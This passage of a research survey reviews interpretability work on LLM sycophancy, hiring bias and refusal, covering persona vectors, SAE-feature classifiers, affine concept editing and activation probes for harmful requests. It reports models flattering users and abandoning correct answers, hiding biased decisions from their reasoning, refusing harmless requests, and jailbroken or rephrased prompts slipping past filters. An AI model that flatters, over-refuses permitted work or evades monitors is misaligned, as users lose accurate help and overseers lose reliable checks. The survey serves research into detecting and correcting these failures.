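3. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the researcher averages its activations over each set of answers.
4. The persona vector is the difference between the two means.
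5. To forecast the next reply in a new conversation, the researcher takes the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and computes its dot product with the vector.

The contrasting prompts change the model's whole manner, including its warmth and how much it praises, so the vector may combine agreement and praise. An operator could use it to check, before the model replies, whether a system prompt has made the model more sycophantic. There is less reason to expect it to distinguish the user who says 5 from the one who says 6, because their prompts differ by one digit and the model may be equally inclined to agree with both. The experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues and Baez and colleagues don't test such forecasts, because they read the activations after the reply.

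Steering experiments show that vectors of this kind affect sycophancy, but so do vectors built for other purposes. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares a sycophancy direction with ready-made vectors for characters such as a sceptic or a judge. In Gemma 2 27B, the sycophancy direction lowered the sycophancy rate by 8.9 percentage points from 59.7%, the sceptic vector by 9.6 and the judge vector by 9.3. In Qwen 3 32B, the sycophancy direction lowered it by 20.9 points from 84% and the sceptic vector by 18.1. The sceptic vector might also make a model doubt users who are right, so a lower sycophancy rate alone doesn't show that the model has become more accurate.

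### Flagging sycophantic replies

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) used seven grades of sycophancy instead of two extremes. They had a model write a neutral reply, then rewrite it three times to be increasingly sycophantic and three times in the opposite direction. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on the replies and, from the 65,536 features of an SAE on layer 19, kept those whose average activity never fell from one grade to the next, in either direction. This should remove features that happen to differ between two sets of examples but don't follow the strength of the behaviour.

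A linear classifier on these features sorted replies into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting with 98.3% accuracy. On three new subjects (culture, office life and politics outside the United States), it was 98.3 to 100% accurate. Without feature selection, the best classifier did equally well on the original data but was only 90.0 to 96.7% accurate on the new subjects. The scores on the new subjects are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 test replies per subject. If so, feature selection reduced the errors per subject from 2–6 to at most one.

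Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read only the text, scored 60.0 to 63.9% on the original data. This comparison is unfair to Gemini because each reply's correct label was the grade the generating model had aimed for. When Bohacek and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the replies from −10 (extreme rejection) to +10 (extreme sycophancy), those meant to be neutral averaged 6.0. A text monitor that called such a reply sycophantic was marked wrong, while the classifier had learned from examples to call it neutral.

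The original questions ask people with a stated background for their opinions, so the results provide little evidence about arithmetic. Several of the selected features track formal honorifics, superlatives and grand claims in role-play. Two replies of "Yes, that's right", one correct and one incorrect, would probably score alike on these features.

The directions found by Vennemeyer and colleagues are better suited to estimating false alarms, but they still produce too many for routine use. In the late layers of Llama 3.3 70B, they correctly classified 92.5% of sycophantic agreements and misclassified 5.8% of genuine agreements as sycophantic. If 1% of agreements were sycophantic, about six out of seven alarms would be false. The tests used simple questions to which the model knew the answer, and real conversations are likely to be harder. The evidence supports using such detectors to choose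 conversations for review, but not to correct or block replies automatically.

### Steering away from sycophancy

Bohacek and colleagues also used their features for steering and measured the result with ELEPHANT, a benchmark for sycophancy in advice and other social situations. The score is the share of three behaviors present in the replies: validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance, and accepting the user's framing without question. Lower scores are better. On 50 test questions, clamping all the selected sycophancy features to zero gave a score of 0.33, the same as a system prompt against sycophancy, while a persona vector scored 0.43. The advantage over the persona vector is uncertain because other ways of clamping the features scored between 0.42 and 0.48.

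None of the three criteria concerns accuracy, so a model could improve its score by contradicting every user, even one who correctly says that 18 − 12 is 6.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked whether steering made replies less coherent. A language model rated the sycophancy and coherence of replies to 20 prompts in which users expressed mistaken beliefs, using a scale from 0 to 100. Steering against sycophancy lowered the sycophancy rating by 5 to 11 points in three small open models, but only the largest reduction was clearly greater than the statistical uncertainty. Coherence fell by at most 3 points. Every user in the test was wrong, so the test could not show whether the steered models would still agree with users who were right.

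Another limitation is that a direction built from few examples contains much that is unrelated to sycophancy. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, built directions for sycophancy and four other behaviours from 50 pairs of answers each. They used GPT-4o mini to judge the relevance of SAE features from their labels, and removed those judged irrelevant, which were more than 93.6% of the features that contributed to the directions. After they also added related features, steering made Llama 3 8B sycophantic on 34% of test questions, up from 20% with the original direction.

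The improvement suggests that much of what they removed was noise, but labels are an unreliable way to identify it. In the study by Bohacek and colleagues, one feature that rose steadily with sycophancy was labeled as relating to list markers in German and Russian, so a filter that relies on labels would probably have discarded it.

### Screening training data

A persona vector can also help a developer find training examples likely to make a model more sycophantic. For a prompt $x$ with the training reply $y$, one lets the model write its own reply $y'$ and computes the projection difference,

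$$v \cdot \left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right],$$

where $v$ is the persona vector and $a$ the activation. A high value means that the training reply is more sycophantic than what the model would have written anyway.

Suppose a training reply agrees with the user that 18 − 12 is 5 and has a projection of 3, while the model's own reply corrects the user and has a projection of 1. The difference is 2. Another training reply agrees that 18 − 12 is 6, and so does the model's own reply. Both have a projection of 2.5, so the difference is 0. The raw projections of the two training replies, 3 and 2.5, would barely separate them, but filtering by the difference keeps warranted agreement in the training data.

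In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this method by retraining models. They used four datasets in which half the examples were harmful: bad medical advice, extreme opinions, insecure code and mistakes in mathematics. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, trained a model on the rest and had a language model rate its behaviour. This substantially reduced the unwanted trait, while training only on the removed examples made it stronger. The main results concern a trait called "evil", but they report largely similar conclusions for sycophancy.

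Computing the projection difference took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples. The raw projection, which uses only the training reply, took 57 seconds, and influence functions, which estimate how each example changes the model's parameters, took 1,161 seconds. The two projection methods worked well when the training data resembled the behaviour under test, as with medical advice and opinions. They were less reliable on the mathematical mistakes, where the raw projection sometimes failed completely. A developer using them could therefore miss data that causes sycophancy indirectly.

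Yang and colleagues applied raw projections to the training data of three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, with preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy because people often prefer flattering answers. The average projections for the two stages were similar in two of the three models, but the four highest-scoring datasets all came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

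The highest-scoring datasets contained many subjective texts and cheerful words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", so the projection may partly measure a cheerful tone. Yang and colleagues say their scores don't prove causation, and they did not retrain the models without the suspect data.

Even so, screening training data is the best-supported use of these vectors. Kowal and colleagues showed by retraining that the scores can predict what a model will learn. A false alarm wastes only one training example or a few minutes of a reviewer's time. In a test on real conversations, again for the "evil" trait, a model trained on only the safest 5% of the data followed instructions as well as one trained on all of it.

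### Comparing versions of a model

Developers also want to know whether a new version of a model is more sycophantic than the last. Yang and colleagues tested the three open models after each stage of training. The table gives the share of replies in which a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and the share in which it agreed with the user's opinion. The base model is the version before any fine-tuning.

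| Model | Abandoned a correct answer: base, fine-tuned, final | Agreed with an opinion: base, fine-tuned, final |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 66%, 53%, 43% | 71%, 92%, 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78%, 61%, 68% | 72%, 80%, 94% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59%, 51%, 46% | 72%, 85%, 94% |

From the base model to the final one, all three became less likely to abandon a correct answer but more likely to agree with opinions. A single sycophancy score would hide these opposite changes. Yang and colleagues measured internal projections relative to the average training example in each version, so the values aren't comparable between versions and can't replace such tests.

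Activations can help explain why versions of a model differ in sycophancy. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, looked for SAE features that indicate that the model is addressing someone, for example by comparing instructions to respond to a user and instructions to continue a text. Strengthening these features increased sycophancy in the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and weakening them reduced it. The changes were statistically significant in 112 of 120 comparisons for the chat models, but in only 4 of 64 for the base models.

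Strengthening the most effective of these features made Gemma's chat version abandon 85% of its correct answers, up from 75%. Weakening the same kind of feature lowered the share only from 75% to 74%. Sun and colleagues limited the steering strength so that accuracy on a general knowledge test would fall by at most 5%.

To test whether the effect depends on who the user is, they trained Gemma base models on conversations that labelled the user "John". The models were about as sycophantic towards people with other names. Fine-tuning alone, before any preference training, made the models much more sycophantic on most measures. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the fine-tuned models likewise scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. A developer who compares only the versions before and after preference training would therefore miss most of the change.

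## Bias: demographic directions and unequal decisions

A biased decision can look reasonable on its own, so it is harder to catch than a sycophantic answer, which a reader who knows the facts can check. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave Claude 4 Sonnet the same CV under two names for an IT job at Meta. The applicant had about 20 years of technical experience in the military and a degree in electrical engineering. The model recommended interviewing Tamika Williams, explaining that the core skills would transfer to a private company. It rejected Todd Baker, citing the mostly military experience and an outdated CV format, and mentioned neither race nor gender in either explanation.

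### Four meanings of bias

People use the word "bias" for at least four things:

- Hateful text abuses a group, like the output Claude 3 Sonnet produced when researchers clamped its feature for slurs. A reader can recognise it from the words.
- A stereotype is a general belief about a group that the model states or assumes, for example by making every nurse in its stories a woman.
- A demographic representation is a pattern in the activations that tracks a person's race or gender. It isn't a fault in itself, since a model needs one to choose the right pronoun.
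- An unequal decision is one that changes when only the person's race or gender changes.

The last of these is counterfactual because it depends on what the model would have decided about the same person under another name, so a feature's activation in one reply can't show it. Adding a second reply under another name still can't show systematic bias, because changing the name can change decisions in either direction.

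Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, measured this with pairs of CVs that differed only in the name. Each of 14 models judged 24,024 pairs for real American job postings. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the applicant with a typically White name got an interview, $c$ the number in which only the one with a typically Black name did, and $N$ the number of all pairs. The gap in interview rates is

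$$\frac{b - c}{N}.$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, which gives a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. In almost a third of the pairs where the name made a difference, however, it helped the Black applicant. An auditor who saw only one of those pairs would have got the direction of the bias wrong. To check that a gap isn't due to chance, the researchers used McNemar's test,

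$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c},$$

which gives about 186 here. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. For a single pair with different outcomes, such as Tamika's and Todd's, the formula gives 0.

The gap can also be small when many decisions depend on the name. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two applicants received different decisions in 15% of pairs, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points in favour of Black names. Some of the differences may be due to the particular names rather than to race.

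The direction of the bias has changed since 2023. All 13 newer models in the study either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. In a field experiment at 108 large American companies, the study's human benchmark, employers favoured White names by 1.6 points.

### Gaps that appear in realistic tests

Gao and colleagues used short prompts, which may make models look fairer than they would be in use. Karvonen and Marks took 111 real CVs from IT workers, varied the names and pronouns, and told the model in every test not to discriminate. When the prompt contained little else, the interview rates of Black and White applicants differed by at most about 2 percentage points in four open models.

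The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always favouring Black applicants over White ones and women over men. With Meta's description, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps in the commercial models were about as large after the researchers deleted the company's language about diversity, so that language wasn't the only cause.

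Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10%. A text monitor would have missed the bias, because keyword searches and a GPT-4o review found no mention of race or gender in the models' reasoning, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender.

### Affine concept editing

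Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the activations instead. They found the directions for race and gender in a synthetic dataset of short decision scenarios, such as hiring and credit, in which the people differ in race and gender. For each layer, they took the difference in means between the two groups, $\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$, averaging over all tokens. They then divided each entry by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. Along this direction, $u$, they set a neutral target halfway between the two groups:

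$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^{+} \cdot u + \mu^{-} \cdot u\right).$$

While the model reads a CV, the edit moves every activation to the target for both race and gender:

$$x' = x - \sum_{d \,\in\, \{\text{race},\ \text{gender}\}} \left(x \cdot u_d - b_d\right) u_d.$$

Suppose the race direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the means of the two groups score 2 and 6 along it, so the target is the midpoint, 4. An activation of (5, 4) scores 6.2. The edit subtracts 2.2 times the direction, which gives (3.68, 2.24), with a score of 4. An activation from the same CV under the other name also scores 4 after the edit.

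This method, affine concept editing, comes from *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), which used it to control refusals. A simpler method, ablation, sets the score to 0. In the example, this would give (1.28, −0.96), well away from the typical scores of both groups. In early tests, ablation damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

After the edit, the gaps in the four open models were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The table shows the side effects on MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge, and on the share of all applicants the model would interview in the realistic setting.

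| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Interview rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

The correction of bias, which Karvonen and Marks give as the main reason for the changes in interview rates, can't explain the result for Gemma 3 12B. If the edit closes a gap by moving one group to the other group's rate, the average rate changes by half the gap. Even closing a gap of 15 points, the largest they saw with any single instruction, would change the average by only 7.5 points. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient towards everyone, and an employer using the edited model would have to hold a quarter more interviews.

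The directions transferred from synthetic scenarios to real CVs, a better result than for many deception probes. An earlier attempt, described in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had transferred poorly. Nguyen and Tan (2025) studied two small models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, one of which, Gemma 2B, favoured White applicants in simulated university admissions. They searched for a set of directions along which swapping two applicants' activations changed the decision as a change of name would. Averaging the activations across races along these directions reduced Gemma's bias by 37 to 57%, but the correction could fail when they reworded the prompt or stated the applicant's race.

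One possible reason is that Nguyen and Tan fitted their directions to decisions in one prompt format, while Karvonen and Marks averaged over many scenarios and edited every layer and token. The difference in model size may also matter. Both methods require access to the model's activations. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) points out that companies using Claude or Gemini through an outside service have few options beyond changing the prompt or removing names.

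### Differences inside the model but not in its decisions

If a model can pass a simple test but fail a realistic one, its activations might give an early warning. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such a warning in three small Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. They computed a direction for expertise by subtracting the mean activation on sentences by novices ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic") from the mean activation on sentences by experts. People who asked a question about their own profession generally scored higher on this direction than people from other fields, as they should.

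In the hiring test, CVs with names from different demographic groups had different expertise scores, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. Steering showed that the direction can affect decisions. In Gemma 2 2B, adding it raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests can underestimate bias, and that an adversarial prompt or further training might make the hidden differences appear in the model's behaviour.

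That is possible, but they did not test it. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so a group's higher score there may not be an advantage. A test with 111 CVs could also miss a gap of 2 or 3 points, so the hiring rates may not be as equal as they look. For questions about professions, the paper's text describes differences in expertise scores between racial groups, but the plot's caption reports no significant differences for race or gender.

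Karvonen and Marks tried to predict bias in a similar way. They identified the SAE features that contributed most to a model's choice between "yes" and "no" in simple tests. Models with more race and gender features among these seemed to be more biased in realistic tests. They did not draw a firm conclusion because they had few models and many ways to analyse them. Their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

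### What alignment training changes

Most newer models favour women and Black applicants. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) traces this to alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. The study tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two applicants with different qualifications, whose CVs stated their gender, race and disability status. Models with alignment training chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black applicants 8% more often than White ones, and disabled applicants 6% less often than others.

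In ten comparisons between a model and its version before this training, the advantage for women and the advantage for Black applicants each grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disability grew 2.5-fold. But the weight on qualifications also grew, by a factor of 3.4 to 4.5, because the untrained versions had given them almost no weight. Relative to qualifications, gender and race became only slightly more important, and disability became less important. The training made the models respond more strongly to almost everything in the CV, which doesn't make the remaining differences any fairer to the applicants.

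To see where the change occurs inside a model, Wang and colleagues altered one demographic label of the first applicant and compared the activations at the last token of the prompt. At each layer they computed

$$(h' - h) \cdot (w_1 - w_2),$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the activations before and after the change, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the vectors that the model uses to score the answers "1" and "2". A positive value means that the label makes the first applicant more likely to win. In the last layer of Olmo 3 32B, alignment training raised this value by 0.440 for Black applicants and 0.267 for women, but lowered it by 0.083 for disabled applicants.

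These figures match the models' choices, but they are weak evidence about the cause because the last layer's activations almost directly determine the answer. Averaged over all layers, the change for disability was slightly positive (0.049), but smaller than for gender (0.094) and race (0.184).

Wang and colleagues suggest that the training data explains the difference. Olmo 3's safety examples argue for the equal standing of disabled people 34% less often than they do for gender equality and 40% less often than for racial equality. Retraining a model on more balanced data would test this explanation much better than these counts do.

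### Side effects on other kinds of bias

An intervention against one kind of bias can change another. For example, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features and measured the effect on BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark covering nine kinds of social bias. Moderate steering hardly affected the model's general knowledge. However, turning the gender bias awareness feature up from the bottom to the top of the moderate range raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on texts about age bias.

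The effects on political questions were just as hard to predict from the labels. Steering with a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while steering with a feature about immigration itself changed it by only 3.9. The best results came from features for neutrality and for presenting multiple perspectives, which tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias. The multiple-perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17% without reducing the model's accuracy. In a few preliminary experiments, changing the prompt had side effects comparable to those of steering.

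Affine concept editing may have smaller side effects because it moves activations to a neutral midpoint instead of pushing them in one direction. Karvonen and Marks measured its effect only on Black and White applicants and on men and women. Since alignment training moved disability in the opposite direction from race and gender, an employer who corrects for race and gender should separately check the effect on disabled applicants.

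The choice of metric also matters. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) reports that editing text to reduce one measure of demographic disparity lowered that measure but raised another when independent models were the judges.

### Proxies and lost information

Removing the race direction from a model's activations can also reduce bias from details that correlate with race, such as an applicant's college. Karvonen and Marks tested this with anonymous CVs that mentioned an alumni network. Some named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. Removing this direction greatly reduced the gaps, although the researchers had not used colleges to find it. This suggests that the models infer race from the college and represent it much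 as they do when they infer it from a name.

Other proxies can affect a decision without passing through a representation of race or gender. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) illustrates how much disparity can remain, using the standard Adult dataset and no language model. When the auditors corrected every decision they had flagged as biased, the ratio between the two sexes' rates of favourable decisions rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below the usual threshold of 0.80, because education and hours worked also correlate with sex.

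Whether the remaining difference is unfair depends on the standard of fairness. Affine concept editing is meant to produce the same decision for identical CVs, whatever the name. It can do this even if interview rates still differ between groups with different qualifications. An employer that wants equal interview rates has to reconsider its criteria.

Some debiasing demonstrations are also too easy to show whether a method can handle subtle proxies. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues removed gender-related SAE features from a model that classified short biographies. The critique *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that removing features for specific words would have been enough for this task.

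The opposite objection is that the edit may delete information the model needs. This is a serious concern in medicine, where some conditions, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, are more common among Black patients. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, found an SAE feature in Gemma 2 that was active on "African American" in hospital notes and also on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Strengthening it made the 2-billion-parameter model write that the patient was Black. It also raised by 51 percentage points the share of patients the model judged likely to become belligerent, though none of the model's explanations gave race as a reason.

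Switching the feature off worked well in a simple task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the model to invent patients who abused cocaine, 88% of them were Black. This fell to 46% without the feature, and to 64% with a prompt against stereotypes. Removing the feature was less successful in more realistic tasks with real patients' notes. It might also make the model worse at detecting a history of cocaine use, since the feature is active on that as well. Ahsan and Wallace therefore want to remove race only from medical judgements where it is irrelevant.

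In hiring, the objection is weaker because a name is not a qualification. Karvonen and Marks also don't try to erase what the model knows about race and gender in general. MMLU scores fell only slightly in three of the four models, which suggests that those models kept most of their knowledge. An operator can limit the risk further by applying the edit only when the model is screening applications.

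### Auditing and correction

A race direction would make a poor alarm for bias in individual decisions, since it would probably respond to almost any CV with a racially distinctive name. In the test of GPT-3.5-turbo, changing the name altered the outcome in only 5.8% of pairs. If an alarm went off for every such CV, about 94% of the alarms would concern decisions that didn't depend on which of the two names was used. An operator worried about one decision can run the model again with a different name, which doesn't require access to activations.

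Passing doubtful decisions to a person may not help much either. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with a simulated AI whose recommendations favored some races. They followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was only moderate.

These directions are better suited to correction, because the operator can apply it to every application without knowing which decisions were biased. They can also help an auditor explain a gap that paired CVs have revealed. If editing the race direction closes the gap, as it largely did for the colleges, the model was probably responding to race and not to something else about the applicants. Karvonen and Marks's prompts typically contained no detailed job descriptions, so an employer would need to repeat the paired test with its own descriptions,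 before and after the edit.

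## Harmful content: topic, intent and refusal

A filter for dangerous requests has to consider the subject of a request, but the subject alone doesn't determine whether the request is harmful. A historian might ask why a group carried out a chemical attack and how the authorities responded, while someone else might ask for help with such an attack. The table separates four things that a detector might pick up in these exchanges.

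| Exchange | Dangerous topic | Harmful request | Harmful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers the historian | Yes | No | No | No |
| The model refuses to answer the historian | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The model refuses to help with an attack | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model helps with an attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A topic detector gives the same result in every row. The Claude 3 Sonnet features for biological weapons and scams probably have the same weakness. A detector of harmful answers works only after the model has begun to write, so a filter that blocks requests before the model answers has to detect harmful requests.

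A reply that doesn't refuse may still be harmless if it is incoherent or useless. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) therefore scored each reply twice. They searched it for phrases such as "I'm sorry" to detect refusals, and used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise harmful content, to judge whether it was safe.

### The refusal direction

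Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between the mean activations for the two sets. They took these activations at the template tokens, which the chat software inserts after the user's text to mark the start of the model's turn. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and template token, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best with little effect on anything else.

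Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, which is good evidence that the direction affects refusal. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide the information because yoga can strain the body.

The evidence about what the direction represents is weaker. The researchers sorted the instructions by harmfulness, but the models refused nearly all the harmful ones and answered the harmless ones. The difference between the two sets could therefore reflect a judgement that the request is harmful, a decision to refuse, or both.

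Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in several languages, cites a 2025 result by Wollschläger and colleagues that whole families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals based on safety or content policy resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of tasks that the model can't do or that the user hasn't explained well enough. Steering along any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. A filter that relies on refusal might therefore react to a historian's question just because it is unclear.

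### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two signals by studying the requests that models handle wrongly. They used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and read the activations at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token before the reply. At each position they computed the mean activation of harmful requests that the model refused, $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$, and of harmless requests that it accepted, $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$. They then scored other activations $h$ by which mean they resembled more:

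$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}}).$$

The informative cases are harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, their scores mostly matched whether the request was harmful, but at the last template token they mostly matched whether the model refused it. If this pattern holds when a model refuses to answer the historian, the activation at the last word of the question resembles those of harmless requests, and a few tokens later it resembles those of refused ones.

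The harmfulness direction is the difference in means at the end of the instruction, and the refusal direction is the difference in means at the last template token. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests could cause refusals. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of harmless requests when the harmfulness direction was added and up to 100% when the refusal direction was added. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

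To distinguish the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests it normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction shifted Qwen2 toward answering "Certainly", as if it now judged the request harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

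This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction influences the model's judgement. The test is less conclusive about the refusal direction, because "No" is also a typical way to begin a refusal. The refusal direction might make the model judge a request as more harmful but also push it towards the word "No", which would hide the change in judgement.

There is still a strong practical reason for a filter to use the harmfulness signal. The refusal signal tracks whether the model is about to refuse, so it adds little when that decision is wrong. It is probably low when a jailbreak has led the model to help with an attack, and high when the model is about to refuse the historian's request.

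Zhao and colleagues built such a filter, Latent Guard, from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It averages the score $s$ over all layers at the end of the instruction and flags the request if the average is positive. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of requests that each classified correctly, with Latent Guard first. The chat model itself had handled all of these requests wrongly.

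| Type of request | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, rephrased to be persuasive | 41.6%, 0.0% | 65.0%, 6.8% | 75.0%, 17.8% |
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak template | 100.0%, 76.0% | 100.0%, 50.0% | 53.5%, 91.4% |
| Harmful, without a jailbreak | 93.9%, 45.5% | 59.3%, 37.3% | 54.6%, 59.4% |
| Harmless, but refused | 100.0%, 84.4% | 78.5%, 50.0% | 91.6%, 50.0% |

Latent Guard did better in ten of the twelve comparisons and needs no second model. But it missed 25 to 58% of the persuasive requests. Some of these had negative harmfulness scores, which suggests that the rephrasing had changed the model's judgement as well as its behaviour, so a filter that relies on that judgement can't catch them.

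The harmfulness signal did survive a different attack, in which the researchers trained models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores hardly changed.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Much of this evidence comes from comparing harmful requests with ordinary ones on unrelated subjects. A direction found that way may partly track dangerous topics, in which case a filter based on it would flag a historian's questions about them. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tests this with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work, such as research, moderation or authorised defence.

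Schwarz trained a difference-in-means probe for each of five open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions. He set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests, then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to new data. On a broad test, the probes had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999. On his main test, which had 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, their AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. They still caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests in the main test, but they also blocked 69 to 99% of the harmless ones (69 of 70 for Llama 3.1 8B).

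The probes' scores partly reflected intent. In 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless twin. But a single threshold can still fail when the topic affects the score more than the intent does. Suppose the request for help with a chemical attack scores 9 and the historian's question 7, while a request for help with a small fraud scores 6 and a bank's question about such frauds scores 4. Any threshold low enough to catch the fraud also blocks the historian. In Schwarz's test, even thresholds chosen on other matched pairs gave an average error of 23 to 33% across harmful and harmless requests, compared with 50% for guessing.

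The errors changed considerably with other classifiers and training data. The ranges in the table cover the models tested on the 70 pairs, and all thresholds were set on other data.

| Probe | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, 200 training examples | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, same examples | 20–67% | 0–21% |
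| Two methods that use covariance, 3,008 examples in 43 categories | 87–97% | 13–26% |

The methods in the last row include the covariance correction to the difference in means. They did much better, but on the other three sets of pairs they caught only 56 to 91% of harmful requests and blocked 5 to 14% of harmless ones. The training data, the method and the way of reading the activations all changed at once, so it is unclear which change caused the improvement.

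Schwarz concludes that probes like his first ones detect risk but don't distinguish contexts. His results support this for probes trained on a crude contrast between dangerous and everyday requests, but they don't show that the activations lack information about context. Probes trained on matched pairs had an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs.

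Even that success may be partly due to wording. A classifier using only the words of the requests reached 0.955 when trained on matched pairs, and adding activations brought no measurable improvement. The harmful and harmless requests evidently differed in vocabulary as well as intent. Schwarz used GPT-5.6 Sol to check his labels, and it agreed with 94% of them but found the same form of request in only 72% of the pairs. But word classifiers trained on the crude contrast scored only 0.535 to 0.567 on the pairs, so the activation probes had learned something beyond vocabulary.

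Part of the context also lies outside the text. Two people can send the same question about a chemical attack, one for a book and the other to plan a crime. If their conversations are otherwise identical, no probe can distinguish the two requests. Schwarz suggests that operators use verified facts, such as the user's role and authorisation, along with human review.

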